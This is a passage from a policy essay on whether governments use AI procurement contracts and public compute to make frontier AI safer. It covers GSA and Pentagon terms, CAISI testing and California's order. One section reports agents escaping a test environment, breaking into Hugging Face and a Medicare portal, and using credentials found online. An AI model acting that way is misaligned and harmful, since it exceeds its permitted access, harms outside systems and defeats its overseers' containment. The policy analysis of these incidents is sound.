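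Because the platform links data and equipment that nobody else has, the Energy Department could ask more of developers than its 230 megawatts would suggest. A developer that can't get fusion data elsewhere, for example, would find it hard to refuse the department's terms, however many chips it owns. The department has drafted a model agreement for companies and laboratories that win Genesis funding, using the flexible "other transaction" type of contract that the Pentagon also uses (Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026)). But it also relies on companies for the machines. Its supercomputing centers are expanding through "novel public-private partnerships", according to another Department of Energy presentation, and the more of the platform companies own, the weaker the department's position as supplier.

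### Built for research

Most governments built these programs for purposes other than leverage, so judging them by it may seem unfair. The UK set up AIRR because its researchers had an "acute under-provision" of computing power. The National Science Foundation is paying $35 million over five years to run NAIRR, and Frank Würthwein, director of the NAIRR operations center, hopes the program will help with "ambitious ideas and discoveries that might otherwise remain out of reach" (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The NAIRR pilot did well by that measure.

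There is a good argument for keeping the conditions on public compute light. Heavier conditions would apply to a doctoral student studying proteins but not to xAI. They might also make research less independent, including research that criticizes the government or its suppliers.

The argument is weaker for the newer programs, which are meant to gain influence. The UK fund is meant to keep companies, expertise and decisions in the country. International Trade Administration (2026), a US government guide for exporters, quotes the British government as saying that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control", and adds that the British accept they can't build without American companies. The British government presumably means leverage over those companies and the US government. A country with some machines and promising startups of its own can bargain a little harder for access to chips and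 models.

Public models could help in the same way when a government buys AI. Suppose a publicly funded open model were worth 35 to the hypothetical ministry, compared with 20 for the best rival. The ministry would then lose 25 by walking away from its developer, instead of 40. Apertus is probably not good enough to replace a frontier model for difficult work, but a ministry that mostly uses AI to translate letters and summarize forms may not need a frontier model.

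## Has either kind of leverage been used to make AI safer?

Governments have rarely used either kind of leverage to make AI safer. They have used purchases and computing grants to get low prices, politically neutral answers, open models and shares in startups. For a frontier developer, safety work would mean testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what goes wrong and publishing a plan for severe risks. Governments have gotten some of this, mostly through voluntary agreements and ordinary laws. The most forceful use of buying power in 2026 was the Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop its two limits on military use.

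### What buyers require

The firmest conditions on US federal purchases concern data security. GSA tells agencies that any cloud service they buy must have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it. Authorization shows how well a company protects its servers, but not whether the model running on them would help someone build a weapon. GSA's October clause lets the government assess models for safety, but sets no standard they must meet.

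The clause's 72-hour rule for reporting incidents is also narrow, since it covers only incidents that may put government data at risk. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital network during a test, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it to GSA under either rule.

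The Pentagon's newest conditions are about accuracy and politics. Guidance dated 20 October 2026 gives its buyers standard wording on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" for contracts that involve language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to answer a notice that an output seems to break these principles. Officials may also ask how a developer trained, evaluated and safeguarded the model, so they could learn something about its safety. A model whose answers indicate uncertainty is also a little safer for its users. But the White House memo behind the guidance does not apply to national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, although the memo encourages agencies to follow it there too.

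State contracts contain even less. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, analyzed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Cybersecurity accounted for 3.0%, transparency for 5.3%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%.

California has tried to change this. On 30 March 2026, a month after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop certifications for AI sellers. The Governor's Office announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), lists three subjects on which sellers would have to explain their safeguards: illegal content, bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech. The list does not include testing for dangerous abilities or reporting incidents.

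Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the California order "legally modest." The order gave two departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications that the state may then add to its contracts. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) says the order does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts.

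California requires safety disclosures from large AI developers under a law passed in 2025, StateScoop notes. The law also requires them to report serious incidents to the state. It applies whether or not they sell to California, so the state already had both requirements in law when it issued its purchasing order, which includes neither.

### Testing by agreement

Frontier developers let the US government test models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

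Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testing the public version mostly measures the refusal. Testing the modified version shows whether the model can explain it, which matters if someone gets around the refusal or steals the weights.

NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements," so a developer that gets a bad result can still release the model. NIST's announcement doesn't tie testing to any sale, and the dates suggest that testing wasn't a condition of sale. Anthropic agreed to be tested eleven months before it got its Pentagon agreement. xAI was offering Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 in 2025 and had an agreement for classified work by February 2026, before its testing agreement. Officials may have raised testing and sales together in the spring, since the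 Pentagon announced its eight agreements for classified networks four days before NIST's announcement, and Google, Microsoft and xAI's parent company were among the eight.

Developers have reasons to agree without pressure. They get free testing by people with access to classified knowledge about weapons, and they can tell customers that the government has examined the model. If these benefits outweigh the trouble, the cost of the condition (c in the earlier formula) is negative, and the government needs no leverage.

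The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse the test it most fears. Officials can also change what they test for. CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, can also test only what developers agree to share, because no British law obliges them to hand over a model.

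### After AI agents entered outside systems

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave governments an obvious occasion to use their buying power for safety. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The month before, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had gained unauthorized access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government only on 10 September. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

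OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website, and took data from the Census Bureau's site with login credentials they had found online, according to Conger, Swanson and Kang in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue*. OpenAI said none of the US incidents was a breach. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

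GSA kept buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its new agreement with OpenAI took effect on 1 October, about a week after the US incidents became public, and its agreement with Anthropic followed the same month. On 25 November its price list still listed both companies.

The closest thing to a purchasing response was a warning from FedRAMP director Pete Waterman. On 23 July he said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). His statement was not a rule, and it was aimed at companies that might be victims of such an attack. He asked nothing of the developer whose agents carried one out.

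Australia turned to legislation instead. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting." HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government also plans mandatory standards and a regulator that can impose penalties. The review creates no new duty for now, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare incident.

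A reporting deadline would have had a limited effect in that case because, according to HeadTopics, OpenAI did not detect the breach until August. Under a rule like GSA's, whose deadline runs from discovery, Australia would have heard in August instead of September, but still about two months after the event. To hear sooner, a government would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do during tests, which takes more work than reporting a breach.

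The US government is also considering a general rule on incident reporting. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump set up on 4 October, said it was working out how companies should report incidents, and cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports mandatory (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). The force's recommendations are due by early February 2027. Until then the administration is relying on a voluntary September accord with AI companies, which Trump called "morally binding."

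### Safety work on public computers

Governments that supply compute have supported safety mainly by giving computing time to people who already wanted to study it. The US NAIRR pilot included safe, secure and trustworthy AI among its first research areas. The British government promised its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) priority access to the national AI supercomputers. This access allows more safety research, but it doesn't change how any developer behaves.

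The best-known conditions on commercial users, such as open release and equity, serve aims other than safety, but a government could easily add a safety condition. The operator of a public supercomputer could refuse to let a finished model leave the machine until a public institute had tested it. If the tests took two weeks and cost a startup £50,000 in staff time, while its machine time was worth £2 million, the startup would agree at once. But the tests would probably find little, because models trained on these machines are well behind the frontier, and the companies whose models most need testing train them elsewhere.

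The law can also make such a condition unnecessary. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, whoever owns the chips. California's 2025 law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and ethical AI, but it requires large developers to disclose their safety practices whether or not they use the cluster.

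### The case for governing by contract

Supporters of using procurement to govern AI first point to its speed. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* calls Newsom's approach "faster than legislation and harder to unwind than policy." An agency can add a condition to its next contract without a vote in the legislature, and a signed contract still binds both sides if the governor loses an election.

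The evidence on whether procurement is faster than regulation is mixed. GSA's clause took effect seven and a half months after its first draft. California's 2025 disclosure law took less than nine months from introduction to signature, although it followed the veto of a broader bill the year before. Procurement has a clearer advantage in Washington, where a task force is still deciding whether to recommend mandatory reporting.

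Another argument is that a government ought to check the AI it uses, because public bodies rely on AI in policing, health care and schools, and the people affected can't choose another supplier. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a Center for Democracy & Technology report, argues for using federal purchasing to support responsible AI use. Even Jessica Tillipman, a prominent critic of regulation by contract, accepts part of this argument. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), she says GSA's March draft addressed real gaps, including poor transparency, weak exit rights and too little authority to test.

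Some safety conditions also cost developers so little that even a buyer with little leverage could obtain them. Suppose that reporting every serious incident, including those unrelated to government data, would cost a developer $5 million a year in staff and legal work. Anthropic expects governments to spend about $670 million a year under its GSA agreement. A developer would be unlikely to give up sales on that scale to avoid the expense, though it might worry more about the publicity and investigations that could follow a report. GSA has not asked for such reporting, so nobody knows whether developers would agree to it.

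### The case against

Tillipman mainly objects that a contract is the wrong place to settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. A contract binds only its parties, and if an agency breaks a safety term, the harm will usually have happened before anyone can rule on it. Under an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, a company that disputes the government's conduct must generally keep working and seek money afterwards. Under the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, the company has only whatever dispute process it negotiated.

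She also identifies a conflict in the published parts of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. OpenAI keeps control of its filters, but the military may use the model for all lawful purposes, and it isn't clear which term prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's January memo told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," which suggests the Pentagon would say that lawful use prevails. Altman told OpenAI's staff he hoped its models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them." He expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to promise the military whatever it wanted.

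Altman's remark describes a problem with relying on buyers to make AI safer. If the buyer wants fewer restrictions, the most permissive seller gives the buyer more leverage over all the others. Competition between sellers, which usually helps the buyer get better terms, would then weaken the developers' own safeguards.

Buying power can also weaken the government's own checks. Tillipman's *Governance as a "Blocker"* describes how the Pentagon's January strategy treated security authorizations, testing and evaluation as obstacles and let a new Barrier Removal Board waive them.

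Procurement terms also change with administrations. The Biden administration gave agencies guidance on buying AI responsibly in the autumn of 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which argued in 2024 for using government spending as leverage, was criticizing GSA's neutrality terms by the summer of 2026. Signed contracts are hard to undo, as supporters of procurement say, but this protects bad terms as well as good ones. The Federation of American Scientists found state AI contracts that run for a decade or more.

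Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, object that dependence on private AI moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into contracts, with no public input. That describes the Pentagon's agreements well. GSA's clause is a partial exception, because the agency rewrote it after public comment. Agencies can choose to make procurement public, but nothing required the Pentagon to publish its drafts.

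Many purchases fall outside these rules. City employees can buy cheap AI tools with a government purchasing card, accept donated ones or use free versions, and sellers add AI features to existing contracts without telling anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* concludes that most guidance on responsible AI procurement doesn't apply to the majority of purchases.

### Do purchase terms reach other customers?

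The strongest argument for procurement is that companies will extend the government's terms to all their customers. Section 508's accessibility rules are one precedent outside AI, and Energy Star is another. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency created the Energy Star label for computers that switch to a low-power mode when idle. The next year President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the standard, and low-power modes became a normal feature of computers sold to everyone. The order wasn't the only cause, since manufacturers had begun signing up before it.

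A 2014 study by the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel isolates the effect better. It compared California cities that required their own new public buildings to meet a green building standard called LEED with similar cities that had no such rule. It found that private developers adopted the standard more often in the cities with the rule. Local architects and builders had invested in learning it, which made it easier for private clients to use.

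In both cases, once a company had learned how to meet the standard, meeting it for one more customer cost little. For an AI developer, the cost of extending a condition to every customer depends on the condition. Suppose a separate government version of the model would cost $5 million a year to maintain. If applying the condition to every customer would cost $3 million a year, counting lost sales, the developer will apply it to everyone. If the condition would drive away $50 million of private business, the developer will build the separate version.

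Requirements to keep records of incidents probably carry over to other customers, since the same monitoring can serve all of them. Developers are more likely to meet rules about what a model may say or refuse with a separate version for the government, such as Claude Gov, which had a looser usage policy. GSA's clause also does little to encourage developers to extend safeguards to other customers, because it generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only for its own office work.

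Federal agencies mostly buy AI under rules for commercial products, which, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, limit the government's ability to demand more than is customary in the market. Under these rules, an agency could require a published safety policy, since the leading developers already have one, but it would struggle to require a test that no private customer asks for.
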